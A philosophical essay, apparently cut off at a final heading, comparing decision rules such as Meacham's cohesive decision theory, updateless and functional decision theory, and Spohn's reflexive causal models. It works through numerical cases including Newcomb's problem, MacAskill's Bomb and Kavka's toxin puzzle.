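The fault lies in Meacham's wording, which requires only that Eve's act belong to *some* acceptable plan. It would disappear if she had to consult the same plan every time. In the corrected form of updateless decision theory, the algorithm does this by picking a single function, with a fixed method for breaking ties, and applying it to whatever input it gets. Eve could do something similar, such as always using the acceptable plan with the fewest pieces. With a margin of one thousandth, that is the plan to accept the first ten, so she would stop there. Her initial credences and the ranking of plans never change, so she would arrive at the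 same plan at every offer without having to remember a resolution.

Meacham's rule also needs this repair to handle the man stuck between Damascus and Aleppo. Walking straight to Aleppo and walking straight to Damascus are equally good plans. Once he has taken a step towards Aleppo, a plan that started with a step towards Damascus still counts as one of the best. Nobody following that plan would be where he is now, so it can include any instruction for his present situation, even "turn back", without losing value. The rule as Meacham words it therefore permits him to keep going back and forth, though this is still better than causal decision theory, which requires it.

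### Which version should one adopt?

In *Success-First Decision Theories*, Greene (2018) sets two tests for rules like Meacham's. Someone who follows such a rule should take one box in Newcomb's problem and should smoke in the smoking lesion case. In that case, Susan enjoys smoking, which does her no harm. She believes that it is strongly correlated with lung cancer, but only because a certain condition tends to cause both.

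Let smoking be worth 1 to her and cancer −100, and suppose her credence in cancer is 0.2 conditional on smoking and 0.05 conditional on not smoking. By the evidential formula for acts, smoking is worth 1 − 20 = −19 and abstaining is worth −5, so she should abstain. By the causal formula, smoking is better by 1 whatever her credence in cancer, since abstaining would not protect her. Greene thinks she should clearly smoke, and concludes that we need the causal version of cohesive decision theory. Barnett agrees in *What decision theory provides the best procedure for identifying the best action*, arguing that the correlation remains when we evaluate plans instead of acts.

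That depends on how the condition works. If it makes people smoke by giving them a craving, the craving shows up in their utilities, and a plan can take it into account. People with and without the condition can equally well have the plan "smoke if you crave it", so having it is no evidence of cancer, and the evidential version permits Susan to smoke. Greene and Barnett are right about this version only if the condition also affects how people with the same beliefs and desires act.

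The causal version avoids the problem entirely. The difficulty for it is Newcomb's problem.

### A prediction made before the agent was born

At the end of his article, Meacham claims that rules like his escape the "why ain'cha rich?" argument. This is true of the evidential version in the cases he discusses. Its followers take one box whether the boxes are opaque or transparent, and they back the Yankees whatever the predictor announces. Their choices don't depend on when the predictor made his prediction, because their plan is evidence about it regardless.

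Meacham's discussion of what the Binding Principle would imply suggests that one-boxers can still ask followers of the causal version of his rule why they aren't rich. He points out that a causalist who can bind herself still gets only $1,000 if the predictor makes his prediction before she is born. The causal version prescribes what such a person would bind herself to, and judged causally, the two-box plan is better by $1,000. So followers of this version also take both boxes.

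When the predictor makes his prediction during her lifetime, the verdict depends on what it means to suppose, causally, that she follows a plan. The proposition CS concerns what she will do. A strict causalist could say that her future acts don't influence earlier predictions, in which case she takes both boxes here as well. The answer changes only if we suppose that she has the plan before the prediction, so that the predictor can detect it.

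Greene doubts that the agent's initial credences can settle this. He imagines a prediction made at noon on 1 July 2017. An agent stripped of all her evidence does not know whether she is before or after that moment. Let r be her credence that she is before it. If the predictor is almost perfect, the one-box plan gains her $999,000 more than the two-box plan if she is before the prediction, and costs her $1,000 if she is after it. The one-box plan is therefore better if 999,000r is more than 1,000(1 − r), which requires r to be above 0.001. Greene finds such credences vague or impossible to specify. Even if they were precise, one could reverse the verdict by moving the prediction closer to the earliest date she might occupy, although one-boxers would do just as well as before.

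A defender of the causal version could stipulate that a plan takes effect at the start of the agent's life. When the agent sees the boxes, she normally knows whether she was alive when the predictor studied her, and her plan can use that knowledge. The best plan is then to take one box if she was alive and both if she wasn't. This stipulation removes the obscure credences about dates, but the defender must accept the loss when the prediction was made before the agent's life began.

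Greene would leave that case out. In his view, a decision rule is tested by what follows when an agent adopts it, so the test can't begin until she is able to adopt it. If the prediction came before her birth, it would test whatever produced her, not her rationality. Meacham can't easily say the same, because he uses this case to show that the taunt still works against causalists who can bind themselves. If the case counts against them, it also counts against the causal version of his own rule.

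Barnett tries to keep both the causal approach and the million. In his alternative, the agent's policy is itself a variable in a causal graph, with one arrow leading to the prediction and another to her act. She ranks her acts by

$$EU(a) = \sum_o cr\big(o \mid do(\pi_a)\big)\; u(o)$$

where π_a is the policy of doing a in this decision problem and each o is a possible outcome. The "do", which comes from Judea Pearl's work on causal graphs, means that she supposes the policy set to π_a from outside and traces only its effects. In Newcomb's problem the effects include the prediction, so one-boxing is worth 990,000 with a 99 percent accurate predictor. In the smoking lesion they do not include the lesion, so Susan smokes. Barnett uses the agent's current credences here and has no need of initial ones.

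The rule passes both of Greene's tests, provided that the policy exists early enough to cause the prediction. Barnett identifies an artificial agent's policy with its original source code, which a programmer could finish long before anyone runs the program. A human's policy before her birth is harder to identify. If the predictor had based his prediction on her grandparents' genes, she could claim to control it only by counting those genes as part of her policy.

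### Rules that require an earlier plan

Meacham mentions Bratman, Gauthier and McClennen as allies. Their theories give an agent reason to stick to a plan that she has actually made or committed herself to, whereas his rule applies even to someone who has never made a plan. He stresses that it demands no more willpower or foresight than standard decision theory.

McClennen's theory of *resolute choice* shows the difference most clearly. A resolute chooser resolves to follow the plan she thinks best, and later acts on that resolve. If she hears about Newcomb's problem before the predictor studies her, she can resolve to take one box and later do so. But in the usual story she learns of the prediction only when she is standing in front of the boxes, so she has no resolution to act on, and on Greene's reading she takes both. She would refuse to pay Omega in counterfactual mugging for the same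 reason, since Nesov stipulates that she first hears of the game after the coin has landed. Under the evidential version of Meacham's rule she pays, because the plan to pay was worth 4,950 dollars by her initial credences, even though she had never thought about it.

Gauthier's theory is about keeping one's word. In *Assure and Threaten*, Gauthier (1994) imagines two farmers whose crops ripen a week apart. The first needs his neighbour's help next week and could return it the week after, but he is about to retire to Florida and will never see his neighbour again. Suppose he values the neighbour's help at 10 and helping in return at −4. He would do best to get the help and leave without returning it. But he is a poor liar and his neighbour is a good judge of sincerity, so he will get help only if he sincerely promises to return it. He can't sincerely promise something he expects to have good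 reason not to do.

Gauthier therefore has him compare whole courses of action he can choose. Giving a sincere assurance and keeping it is worth 6, and harvesting alone is worth 0. Giving a sincere assurance and breaking it would be worth 10, but he can't choose this, since choosing to give the assurance involves intending to keep it. When the neighbour's turn comes, he could save 4 by leaving, but Gauthier concludes that he has a better reason to help, because helping is part of the best course he could have chosen.

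Meacham's rule gives the same advice if the farmer's initial credences reflect how well the neighbour can judge him. The evidential version gives it even if nobody has promised anything. Suppose the neighbour helps unasked because he judges that the farmer returns favours. The plan "return help when you get it" is still worth 6, and "never return help" is worth 0.

Gauthier had earlier proposed, more generally, that an agent should perform an act if it belongs to a plan that was best at some previous time. Greene notes that this leaves open which time to use. In Newcomb's problem, the best plan just before the prediction is to take one box, but just after it the best plan is to take both. Meacham always judges plans by the agent's initial credences, while McClennen judges them from the time when the agent resolved on a plan.

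Meacham's solution has a drawback for people who don't trust themselves to follow their plans. Suppose an alcoholic would enjoy an evening at the bar if she stayed sober, but thinks she would probably drink. A sober evening there is worth 5, a drunken one −50 and staying at home 0, and her credence that she would drink is 0.9. By the standard formula, going to the bar is worth 0.1 × 5 + 0.9 × (−50) = −44.5, so she should stay at home. Cohesive expected utility, however, is the value of a plan assuming she follows it, so "go and don't drink" is worth 5. By Meacham's rule she should therefore go to the bar, even though she will probably drink there. Meacham acknowledges this as another counterintuitive consequence.

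Gauthier later moved further away from a rule of Meacham's kind. According to Greene, he came to think that an agent should carry out a plan only if doing so leaves her better off than if she had never committed herself to it. The farmer meets this condition when he helps his neighbour, since he ends up with 6 instead of 0. Someone whose threat has failed does not meet it if carrying out the threat would hurt her too. An agent who owes Omega 100 dollars after the coin has landed tails also fails to meet it by paying, even if she had resolved in advance to pay. Meacham's rule has no such condition, so under its evidential version she should pay.

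## Should an agent act on credences she no longer has?

An agent who pays Omega under cohesive decision theory is acting on credences she gave up when she saw the coin. Meacham reports that several people complained about this, asking why she should choose what seems reasonable by her initial credences rather than her current ones. Her current credences normally take account of everything the old ones did and more. Meacham calls the worry natural but thinks it is hard to turn into a compelling argument.

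### Meacham's reply

If "reasonable" means what standard decision theory prescribes, Meacham says, the complaint assumes the theory he disputes. If it means what cohesive decision theory prescribes, the agent already does what is reasonable by her current credences, because they help determine which of her plan's instructions applies. If the critics are asking why anyone should believe the rule, he answers that we are justified in believing it to the extent that its advice is intuitively correct.

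The point about current credences is true, but it is unlikely to satisfy a critic, who wanted those credences to count when the agent compares acts.

Meacham's reply that the complaint begs the question is better, but a critic needs a much weaker premise than standard decision theory. In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, MacAskill (2019) proposes *Guaranteed Payoffs*, the principle that an agent who is certain of the state of the world and of each act's utility should choose the act with the highest utility. Causalists and evidentialists can both accept it, since it doesn't cover choices under uncertainty. The evidential version of Meacham's rule violates it by requiring someone who can see a million dollars in one box to leave the thousand in the other. Meacham can reject the principle, but he then has to rely on his claim that the rule gives intuitively correct advice, and whether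 it does depends on the case.

### Whose initial credences?

The advice also depends on what "initial credences" are. Meacham considers three candidates:

- The credences the agent actually had first. He finds this choice arbitrary, since one could equally well pick her last ones.
- The credences she ought to have if she had no evidence whatsoever, which he calls "ur-priors". He finds this more attractive. Objective Bayesians think that these are the same for everyone, while subjective Bayesians allow them to differ.
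- The initial credences of an ideal subject in her situation, a suggestion he credits to Dennis Whitcomb. One could then use the ideal subject's initial utilities too.

The choice matters when an agent's first credences already reflect what is in the transparent boxes, because even an evidential planner then takes both boxes. She need not be completely certain of the contents, since the one-box plan is better only if her initial credence that the million is there is more than 0.001 higher given that plan than given the two-box plan.

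If the rule uses her actual first credences, she takes both boxes, while a neighbour who didn't know the contents at first takes one, even if they now agree about everything. If it uses the credences she ought to have without evidence, she also takes one box, because nobody can know what is in a box without evidence. For an objective Bayesian, the rule on this reading also recommends the same choice to people who have always wanted the same things and now share the same credences and options.

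Meacham considers an argument that the woman who was certain from the start is still open to the taunt "why ain'cha rich?" If the prediction comes from a chance process with a 99.9 percent chance of success, then according to the objective chances, one-boxers can expect to gain far more than she can. Meacham answers that if she doesn't know the chances, the argument relies only on her ignorance. If she does know them, her initial credences conflict with what she knows, so it is no surprise that she does badly. This is a fair defence of evidential planning, but it shows a weakness in using an agent's actual first credences, because she would keep acting on a mistake in them even after she had corrected it.

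### A bomb in plain sight

MacAskill objects to Yudkowsky and Soares's functional decision theory, a relative of updateless decision theory, with a case called *Bomb*. An agent must take one of two open boxes. The left box contains a live bomb, and if she takes it she will burn slowly to death. The right box is empty, and taking it costs 100 dollars. A long-dead predictor ran a simulation of the agent to find out which box she would take, and put a bomb in the left box if and only if the simulation took the right one. The predictor errs only once in 10²⁴ cases, and left a note saying that the simulation took the right box and that the bomb is therefore in the left. The agent is the last person in the universe and will never face another predictor, so she can't gain anything later by being the sort of person who takes the left box.

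Suppose burning to death is as bad for her as losing a trillion (10¹²) dollars.

| | As a plan, judged beforehand | As an act, once she sees the bomb |
|---|---|---|
| Take the left box | −10¹² × 10⁻²⁴ = −10⁻¹² | −10¹² |
| Take the right box | −100 | −100 |

Before she sees the bomb, the plan to take the left box has an expected cost of a trillionth of a dollar. It is the better plan unless death is worse for her than losing 10²⁶ dollars, and people run much greater risks than one in 10²⁴ to save 100 dollars. Once she sees the bomb, though, she is certain to die if she takes the left box. Under functional decision theory, she should still take it, which MacAskill finds more implausible than even the worst implications of causal or evidential decision theory. The same is true under the evidential version of Meacham's rule if her initial credences match the figures in the story.

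The causal version need not tell the agent to take the box with the bomb. If the predictor finished her work before the agent was born, none of the agent's plans could affect whether there is a bomb. The best plan by causal standards is then to take the left box if it is empty and the right box if the left one contains a bomb. This version saves the agent's life here for the same reason that it loses the million when the prediction is made before her birth.

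A commenter on MacAskill's essay points out that the story doesn't specify what the simulated agent saw. Suppose she saw an empty left box. An agent who plans to take "left if it is empty, right if there is a bomb" would then lead the predictor to expect "left", and would find a bomb only if the predictor had erred. She would lose 100 dollars in that case, so the plan's expected cost is 100 × 10⁻²⁴, or 10⁻²² dollars. This plan is better than always taking the left box, so an updateless agent who sees the bomb takes the right box, like everyone else. The verdict that she should take the left box despite the bomb follows only if the simulated agent also saw a bomb. The same plan would then lead the predictor to expect "right", and the agent would almost always have to pay 100 dollars.

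On this reading, Bomb has the same structure as the transparent version of Newcomb's problem. An agent who takes one box whatever she sees will find it empty one time in 100, and she then gives up a thousand dollars and gets nothing. MacAskill puts the reader in that agent's position, except that the reader's life is at stake and the chance of ending up there is much smaller. An evidential planner who accepts the loss of the thousand dollars has no principled way to refuse the box with the bomb.

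### The unlucky gambler

Abram Demski, who works on updateless decision theory, answered MacAskill's objections. He thinks taking the left box is optimal given the probabilities that define the problem. He compares an agent who complains that she can now see the bomb to a gambler who accepts a bet at a trillion trillion to one in her favour, loses, and then calls the bet irrational.

But the gambler has already placed her bet, whereas the agent facing the bomb has yet to choose, so she is more like someone who has lost a bet and could still walk away without paying. Demski's comparison shows that it was good to have the plan, which MacAskill need not deny, but not that the agent should still carry it out once she faces the bomb.

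Demski also argues that a decision problem should specify how agents come to face it. Bomb includes a predictor with a known error rate, so he thinks we should judge agents by how they do across all the situations the predictor's procedure might produce. If MacAskill had said only that one box is deadly and the other costs 100 dollars, Demski would consider that a different problem. A critic will reply that the predictor's procedure explains how the bomb got there but gives the agent no reason to take the box containing it.

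MacAskill raises another objection to judging choices by old credences. Suppose someone expected to prefer avocado sandwiches to hummus ones, but then tasted both and found that she prefers hummus. By her old credences, he says, she should choose avocado. Demski answers that the best plan by those credences is to take whichever she turns out to prefer. This reply succeeds because a plan can make her choice depend on what she learns, just as Meacham's traveller can take account of the weather forecast.

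MacAskill himself proposes applying expected utility separately to acts, characters, rules and anything else we might evaluate. A causalist can then say that the best sort of person cooperates in prisoner's dilemmas although the best act is to defect. In Bomb, she could likewise say that the best disposition was to take the left box but the best act now is to take the right one. Demski objects that these evaluations should fit together, so that the best decision procedure follows the best policy and the best policy consists of the best acts. He points out that causalists and evidentialists would often choose a procedure other than their own for their future decisions. Meacham also held this failure of self-recommendation against the standard theories. Demski grants in *Coherent Care* that updateless decision theory isn't perfect, but he thinks people who don't see its appeal are missing something.

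A more recent reply, *Critiques of FDT Often Stem From Confusion About Newcomblike Problems* (2025), relies on the idea behind Yudkowsky's two calculators, that the agent and the predictor depend on the same function. This explains why an agent who would take the left box should almost never expect to see the bomb. But in MacAskill's story the predictor can err, and the question is what the agent should do if the bomb is there anyway.

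### Caring about one's own branch

The comment about what the simulated agent saw also suggests a possible source of the disagreement. If the simulated agent sees a bomb too, the agent can't tell whether she is the simulation or the real person. Suppose she cares only about what happens to *her*. If she is the simulation, she ceases to exist as soon as she chooses, so her choice makes no difference to her. If she is real, the left box kills her. She should therefore take the right one. Her concern for herself alone is an indexical value, which Dai's formula leaves out. An agent who follows the formula in effect cares about her copies as well as herself.

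Another commenter replies that even this selfish agent, before opening her eyes, would want to bind herself to taking the left box. The first commenter accepts this, but thinks the agent could answer that she has made no binding commitment and that, given her values, taking the right box is rational. He doesn't know how to argue against that without showing that such values are somehow wrong. Both commenters agree that she would be rational to take the right box.

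If they are right, defenders and critics of updateless choice may disagree partly about what agents value. But this can't be the whole disagreement, for two reasons. First, the predictor might work out the agent's choice without creating anything conscious, and then there is no second person to care about. (One could insist that any sufficiently accurate model of a conscious person must itself be conscious.) Second, an updating agent ignores the history in which the left box is empty because she is certain that it isn't the actual one, and she need not care less about it.

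### Plans one will not carry out

Under Meacham's rule, the drinker should go to the bar regardless of how likely she thinks she is to drink. With the utilities used earlier, the standard formula favours going only if her credence that she will drink is below 1/11.

Using the agent's current credences instead of her initial ones would not solve the problem of the drinker. The rule calculates each plan's value on the supposition that she follows it, and that supposition excludes a lapse whatever credences she uses. The drinker case therefore raises a separate problem from Bomb, and someone who favours updateless choice could change how the rule treats lapses without letting the agent update.

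Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter discussed a case with the same structure in 1986. Professor Procrastinate is invited to review a book. It would be best for him to accept and write the review, but if he accepts he will never write it, which would be worse than declining. Jackson and Pargetter think he ought to decline, because they hold that what he ought to do now depends on what he would do later, a view known as *actualism*. The opposing view, *possibilism*, is that he ought to accept because he is able to accept and write the review. Meacham's rule agrees with possibilism. Possibilists object that actualism lets people use their own faults as an excuse, and actualists reply that if he accepts, the editor will get no review.

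Hedden reaches the actualist verdict from his claim that an agent's only options are the decisions she can make now. On Bratman's account of decisions, nobody can decide to do something she believes she would fail to do. If the drinker believes she would drink, deciding to go and stay sober is not one of her options. Even if she could make that decision, it would probably lead to her getting drunk, so she should stay at home. Hedden allows that her lack of control over her later self may still be irrational, even though tonight's decision is not.

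Meacham could amend his rule to evaluate *adopting* a plan, including the risk that the agent lapses. The drinker would then stay at home. But Meacham would have to specify when an agent adopts a plan, and he designed the rule for agents who may never have made a plan.

### Does rationality concern single moments?

Hedden, in *Time-Slice Rationality*, defends a general view that seems to rule out planning of Meacham's kind. He considers a physicist, Fickle Frank, who changes his mind about quantum mechanics several times a day without any new evidence. Frank seems irrational, whereas physicists at a conference who hold the same variety of views do not. Hedden denies that this is because Frank is one person and they are many. The physicists may differ because they have different evidence, and if they all had the same evidence, they too would have to agree. He proposes two theses:

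- *Synchronicity*: what attitudes you ought to have at a time does not directly depend on your attitudes at other times.
- *Impartiality*: your beliefs about your own attitudes at other times play the same role as your beliefs about other people's attitudes.

Hedden's main argument uses puzzles about personal identity. In one, a machine scans a woman in New York, destroys her body and creates two exact duplicates, one in Los Angeles and one in San Francisco. Philosophers disagree about whether either duplicate is the same person as the original. Hedden thinks we can use each duplicate's present evidence to tell what she ought to believe, without settling that question. He also argues that being rational means thinking and acting sensibly from one's own perspective, which consists of one's present mental state.

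Hedden's article concerns belief, but its theses can also be applied to choice. Suppose one of the duplicates stands before the transparent boxes. If Meacham's rule uses a person's actual first credences, she cannot apply it without knowing whether she is the woman from New York, which conflicts with Synchronicity. Meacham's second formula uses only her current beliefs about what her initial credences were, so it satisfies Synchronicity, but it conflicts with Impartiality because it gives her own past a special role. If the initial credences are instead those she ought to have without evidence, the rule conflicts with neither thesis, because these credences are not anyone's earlier attitudes. Hedden's view therefore counts against the first two versions of Meacham's rule but not the third, which Meacham finds more attractive.

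In *Against dynamic consistency*, DiGiovanni uses Hedden's view to argue against updateless choice in general. He treats a person before and after she sees the boxes as two decision-makers with the same values but different evidence. The earlier one may bind the later one if she can, but merely intending the later one to take one box does not bind her. Defenders of updateless choice say that taking one box is the policy that makes the most money. DiGiovanni answers that this is true only from the perspective of someone uncertain about the contents, and the later decision-maker is no longer uncertain, so the defenders are begging the question. Meacham made the same charge against his critics, and it seems fair against both sides.

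DiGiovanni grants that it might be useful to convince oneself in advance that updateless choice is rational. But he notes that some of its defenders appeal to a perspective that nobody ever occupied, since no earlier self "floated around in a void before knowing whether they'd exist". This is a problem for credences without evidence, because they need not have belonged to anyone. That is why they fit Hedden's theses, but it also makes it hard to say that the agent would once have bound herself to the plan they favour.

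Other philosophers reject the focus on single moments. Podgorski, in *A Reply to the Synchronist*, argues that some norms govern processes that take time, such as reasoning. Hedden responds in *Mental Processes and Synchronicity* (2016) that such norms may exist if they derive from more basic norms for single moments. According to *Time-slice rationality and filling in plans* (2017), at least one norm of reasoning extends over time, namely that people should fill in the details of their partial plans. This norm supports Bratman's view of planning more than Meacham's, because Meacham's plans already assign an act to every decision problem.

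A more direct defence of planning would be that if it is rational to choose a plan, it must be rational to carry it out. Schwarz examined this principle in 2021 and found that some forms of causal decision theory violate it. But he was considering cases where no relevant information arrives between the choices. Someone who accepts the principle in those cases can still say that seeing a bomb changes what it is rational to do.

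*Reframing LessWrong style decision theory as commitment* (2026) proposes keeping the updateless verdicts but no longer presenting them as decision theory. On this proposal, an agent follows the plan out of something like cooperation with her past self. This helps explain why she might knowingly choose the worse act, as she might when keeping a promise. But it is less clear whom she would be cooperating with if she first heard of the predictor when she saw the bomb.

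## Spohn: why a causal decision theorist should take one box

Spohn's argument for one-boxing depends on when an agent makes her decision. If she makes it early enough, it can influence what a predictor does, and a causal decision theorist may count that influence in the decision's favour. The argument doesn't require anyone to act on credences she has given up. Spohn had been a committed two-boxer since 1976, content with the answer that two-boxers can't help it if someone rewards irrationality, but that answer later began to sound self-pitying to him. He develops his argument with a puzzle that the philosopher Gregory Kavka published in 1983, because he thinks the argument is even more convincing there than in Newcomb's problem.

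### The toxin puzzle

One evening a scientist offers an agent 10,000 dollars if, by midnight, she has formed the intention to drink a glass of toxin at noon the next day. The toxin would make her feel awful for a few hours but do no lasting harm. A "cerebroscope", a brain scanner that detects intentions, determines whether she gets the money. Whether she then drinks the toxin has no effect on the payment.

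She would gladly be ill for a few hours in return for 10,000 dollars. But by noon the scan result will be fixed, and she will have no reason left to drink the toxin. She can foresee this in the evening, so it seems that she cannot honestly intend to drink it.

Spohn represents the situation with graphs whose arrows stand for causal influence. They contain three kinds of variable:

- An *action variable* is something the agent will settle by acting, such as whether she drinks.
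- An *occurrence variable* is something she can influence at most indirectly, such as the scanner's reading, the payment or how she feels afterwards.
- A *decision variable* is the whole decision situation she is in, meaning her beliefs and desires together with the decision they lead to.

Decision theorists often use "choice" or "decision" for the act itself. Spohn thinks this habit has hidden the solution.

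An ordinary graph of the puzzle leaves the decision out. It has one arrow from drinking to feeling ill and another from the reading to the payment, but none between drinking and the reading. If being ill is as bad for the agent as losing 500 dollars, and p is her credence that the scanner reports an intention to drink, then drinking is worth 10,000p − 500 and not drinking is worth 10,000p. Not drinking is better by 500 for every value of p, just as two-boxing is always better by 1,000.

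Adding a decision she makes at noon changes nothing, because it comes too late to affect the scanner. But the scientist asked her to decide before midnight. An early decision is a *common cause* of her drinking the next day and of the scanner's report of her intention, and both arrows run forwards in time.

Suppose the scanner is right 95 percent of the time whichever way she decides, and she always does what she has decided. Deciding to drink is then worth 0.95 × 10,000 − 500 = 9,000, and deciding not to drink is worth 0.05 × 10,000 = 500. Deciding to drink is better as long as the scanner is right more than 52.5 percent of the time. So she decides to drink, and at noon she empties the glass without reconsidering.

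Spohn calls this kind of model a *reflexive decision model* because the agent's own decision appears in it as a variable with causes and effects. The decision can have effects besides the act.

### Two common causes for Newcomb's problem

In the causalist's ordinary graph of Newcomb's problem, arrows run from the act and from the prediction to the money, but no arrow connects the act and the prediction. The graph does not explain why the predictor is so often right.

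Eells, who argued that even evidentialists should take both boxes, tried to fill this gap. According to a principle of the philosopher Hans Reichenbach, two correlated things have a common cause if neither causes the other. Eells therefore added an unknown factor X, perhaps a character trait, that influences both the prediction and, through the agent's decision, the act.

An agent who knows her own decision situation learns nothing more about the prediction from her act, so Eells has her take both boxes. Her decision situation is said to *screen off* the act from the prediction.

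Spohn proposes instead that the decision itself is the common cause of the act and the prediction, an idea he calls "almost shamefully simple". In all three graphs below, arrows also lead from the act and the prediction to the money.

| Graph | Other arrows | Better choice |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary causal graph | none | both boxes |
| Eells | X → decision → act; X → prediction | both boxes |
| Spohn | decision → act; decision → prediction | one box |

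If the predictor is 99 percent accurate, deciding to take one box is worth 990,000 and deciding to take both is worth 11,000. These are the same values as in the evidential calculation, but here the probabilities express the decision's influence on a later prediction. If the decision has this influence, a causal decision theorist has no reason to ignore it. She may doubt, however, whether Spohn's graph fits Newcomb's problem.

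### Three stories about smoking

Spohn's figures are the same as evidential decision theory's, so he has to explain why he still counts as a causalist. He does this by comparing three stories about smoking and lung cancer.

In the true story, smoking causes cancer, so one should not smoke. The gene story is a version of the smoking lesion case, in which a gene tends to cause both cancer and the desire to smoke. Like other causalists, Spohn says a person who wants to smoke should do so in this case. This story has the structure of Eells's graph. In the desire story, the desire to smoke causes cancer by a route that doesn't involve smoking. The desire is therefore a common cause of smoking and cancer, just as the decision is a common cause in Spohn's graph. Spohn says one should not smoke in this case, and should not even want to.

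With the figures used earlier for Susan, the evidential formula for acts favours abstaining in all three stories. Spohn agrees that she should abstain in the true story and the desire story, but disagrees in the gene story. In his view, purely evidential relations matter to a decision only when they exist because the decision itself is a common cause. He adds that two-boxing can't define a causalist, since philosophers class Eells's theory as evidential even though it recommends two boxes.

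This differs from evidential decision theory, but the desire story is less clear than Spohn suggests. Suppose a woman already has the desire. It has already harmed her, or will harm her whether or not she smokes, so abstaining would protect her no more than it would in the gene story. Spohn answers that a rational person would not have the desire. That works only if desires respond to reasons as decisions do, and a craving for cigarettes usually doesn't. So the desire story supports one-boxing only for an agent who can still settle the common cause when she deliberates. The main difficulty for Spohn's account of Newcomb's problem is whether someone already standing in front of the boxes can do this.

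### Deleting a variable from a graph

Agents do not usually include their own decisions in their models of the world, so Spohn wants an ordinary model, without the decision variable, that yields the same recommendations as the reflexive one. He gets it by combining a rule for deleting variables with a procedure from Pearl for representing intervention.

Both apply to *Bayesian nets*, which are causal graphs with matching probabilities. In a Bayesian net, given the values of a variable's direct causes, its other predecessors provide no further information about it, and no smaller set of predecessors would have this effect. Spohn uses these conditions to define direct causal dependence. Direct dependence is therefore relative to the variables in the graph, so an arrow can appear merely because a variable has been left out.

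His rule says which arrows appear. Suppose he deletes the variable C. He keeps every arrow that doesn't involve C. Where there was no arrow from A to a later variable B, he adds one if the original graph contained any of these patterns:

- A → C → B, where C was an intermediate step.
- A ← C → B, where C was a common cause.
- A → D ← C → B, where D is also earlier than B.

The last pattern is rare and harder to see. Suppose rain (C) and a sprinkler (A) both make a lawn wet (D), and rain also makes a river rise later (B). Someone who knows that the lawn is wet and the sprinkler was off can infer that it rained and that the river will rise. If rain is missing from her graph, the river will appear to depend on the sprinkler.

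Spohn supports the rule with a theorem. The reduced graph is exactly the one that fits the remaining probabilities, as long as the original probabilities contain no independencies beyond those the arrows imply, which is true of almost all distributions that fit the original graph. An arrow in a small graph may therefore reflect a common cause that the graph omits.

For the proof, Spohn cites his *Dependency Equilibria and the Causal Structure of Decision and Game Situation* (2003), which had already applied the reflexive point of view to the toxin puzzle and Newcomb's problem. He had therefore published this analysis, and not just a defence of one-boxing, six years before the first LessWrong posts on updateless choice. That answers part of what the note in his Michigan draft left open.

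### Pearl's truncation

The other procedure, *truncation*, represents the difference between watching something happen and making it happen. Suppose low air pressure makes a barometer needle fall and also makes a storm likely. The probability of low pressure is 0.3, and the probability of a storm is 0.8 if the pressure is low and 0.1 if it isn't. An observer who sees an accurate barometer fall should have a credence of 0.8 in a storm. But if she pushes the needle down by hand, she cuts the arrow from the pressure to the needle, so her credence should stay at 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.31.

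In general, the probability of a complete course of events v is the product of the probabilities of each variable's value, given the values of its direct causes:

$$p(v) = \prod_{A \in U} p\big(a \mid pa(a)\big)$$

Here U is the set of all variables, a is the value of A, and pa(a) stands for the values of A's direct causes. An agent who sets the action variables herself removes every arrow that leads to them and drops their factors from the product. If W is the set of the remaining variables, h is what she does and w is what happens to the variables in W, then

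$$p_h(w) = \prod_{A \in W} p\big(a \mid pa(a)\big)$$

She then chooses the course of action with the highest expected utility under these probabilities. Truncation leaves her acts without causes in the model, so anything they do not influence is probabilistically independent of them. Spohn regards this independence as characteristic of causal decision theory and wants to keep it.

### The arrow that points backwards

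If one simply applies the two procedures in turn to the toxin puzzle, no reason to drink remains. The early decision is a common cause of the reading and the drinking, so deleting it leaves an arrow between them. The arrow runs from the reading to the drinking because the scanner reads the agent's brain before she drinks. Truncation then removes the arrow because it ends at an act. Since the reading and the drinking are no longer connected, not drinking is better by 500.

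Spohn therefore modifies his rule for the decision the agent is now making. When he deletes this decision from the model, any arrow between an act it settles and another of its effects must start at the act, even if the other effect happens earlier. The arrow now leads from the drinking to the reading, so truncation leaves it in place. The expected utilities conditional on each act are again 9,000 and 500. In Newcomb's problem, the modified rule leaves an arrow from the act to the prediction, which favours taking one box. Both arrows record only that the act and the earlier event have a common cause missing from the smaller model, not that the act causes the earlier event.

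Eells's graph gives a different result under the same rule because the decision there has only one effect, the act. Deleting the decision produces an arrow from X to the act, and truncation removes that arrow. X still influences the prediction, but nothing connects the prediction with the act, so the agent takes both boxes.

The advice in both puzzles depends on the direction of a single arrow. Spohn defends his choice by arguing that it should not matter when a decision has its other effects. Suppose the scanner records the agent's brain activity at midnight but doesn't analyse it until one o'clock the next afternoon. Under the unmodified rule, the arrow would run from the drinking at noon to the later reading and would survive truncation. So she would have a reason to drink if the analysis took place at one o'clock, but not if it took place at midnight. Spohn finds no justification for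 treating the two cases differently.

Other causalists can agree with him about this and still not drink. They can truncate the graph, cutting the arrow from the decision to the drinking, before they delete the decision. The drinking and the reading are then unconnected, whether they analyze the case at midnight or at one o'clock. This method, too, treats early and late effects alike. Spohn says that only his arrows retain the information about the common cause, but causalists normally hold that an agent should ignore such information when she compares acts. So the formal step makes his position precise but is not an independent argument for it.

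Spohn's better argument is directly about decisions. An agent can act intentionally only by deciding to, so she has to settle which decision to make, and she should count everything that decision causes. On this view she doesn't need the backward arrow, since the figures of 9,000 and 500 already follow from the forward arrows in the reflexive graph.

### Knowing one's own decision

Spohn's reflexive model includes a condition, taken from Eells, that the agent knows which decision situation she is in when she decides. This condition might seem to bring back Eells's argument for two-boxing, because in Spohn's graph, as in Eells's, the decision screens off the act from the prediction. Someone who firmly decides to take one box and then picks up both by accident learns nothing new about what the predictor did. An agent who used her knowledge of her decision when comparing acts would therefore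 find taking both boxes better by 1,000.

Spohn answers that the agent doesn't use this knowledge in deliberation. When he derives the ordinary model from the reflexive one, he removes her certainty about her decision situation and everything that follows from it, including her credences about the act she is deciding on. Since 1977 he has held that a decision model should contain no probabilities for such acts. An agent may believe that she will do what she intends, but this belief comes from the intention and plays no part in forming it. Arntzenius's agents, by contrast, deliberate by adjusting these credences. The reflexive model lets Spohn relax his principle slightly, because the agent can have credences about her acts as long as they aren't used in the comparison that determines what she should do.

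The reply is convincing for the decision itself, since an agent cannot treat her decision as given while she is making it. It is less convincing for the beliefs and desires that lead to the decision, which Spohn puts into the same variable, because she can know those before she decides. If the predictor responded only to them, she could take them as given when she deliberated, and Eells's argument would still apply.

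### Committed all along

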